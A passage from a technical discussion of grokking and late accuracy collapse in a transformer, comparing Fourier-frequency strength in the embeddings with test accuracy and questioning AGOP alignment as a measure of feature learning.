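The transformer also shows that the structure of the solution can persist while accuracy falls. At every stage, the same six Fourier frequencies were the strongest in the embeddings, the vectors that represent each number. Prakash and Martin report the strength of each frequency, and adding their figures gives the share of the total strength in these six. An even spread across all frequencies would give the six about 5%.

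| Stage | Test accuracy of the model analysed | Share in the six frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 13% | 28% |
| After grokking | 100% | 89% |
| After the collapse | 60% | 12% |

After the collapse, these frequencies had a smaller share in the embeddings than before grokking, yet accuracy was much higher than it had been then, so their share can't determine accuracy by itself. They still dominated the average output scores, which means some of the solution must have survived in other parts of the network.

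If features alone determine generalisation, the stripes in the AGOP should weaken as accuracy falls. Or the features could remain useful while later layers start to use them less well. Pasternak saw this with 32% label noise, where a network's accuracy declined late in training while a kernel fitted to its first-layer features continued to improve. Prakash and Martin examine the eigenvalues of WᵀW, not the AGOP, so their results don't show which of these happened.

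Late collapse also exposes a problem with AGOP alignment, which is measured against the finished model. If training continues until the network has collapsed, the finished model has lost its accuracy, but alignment with it would still rise to 1 as the network stopped generalising.
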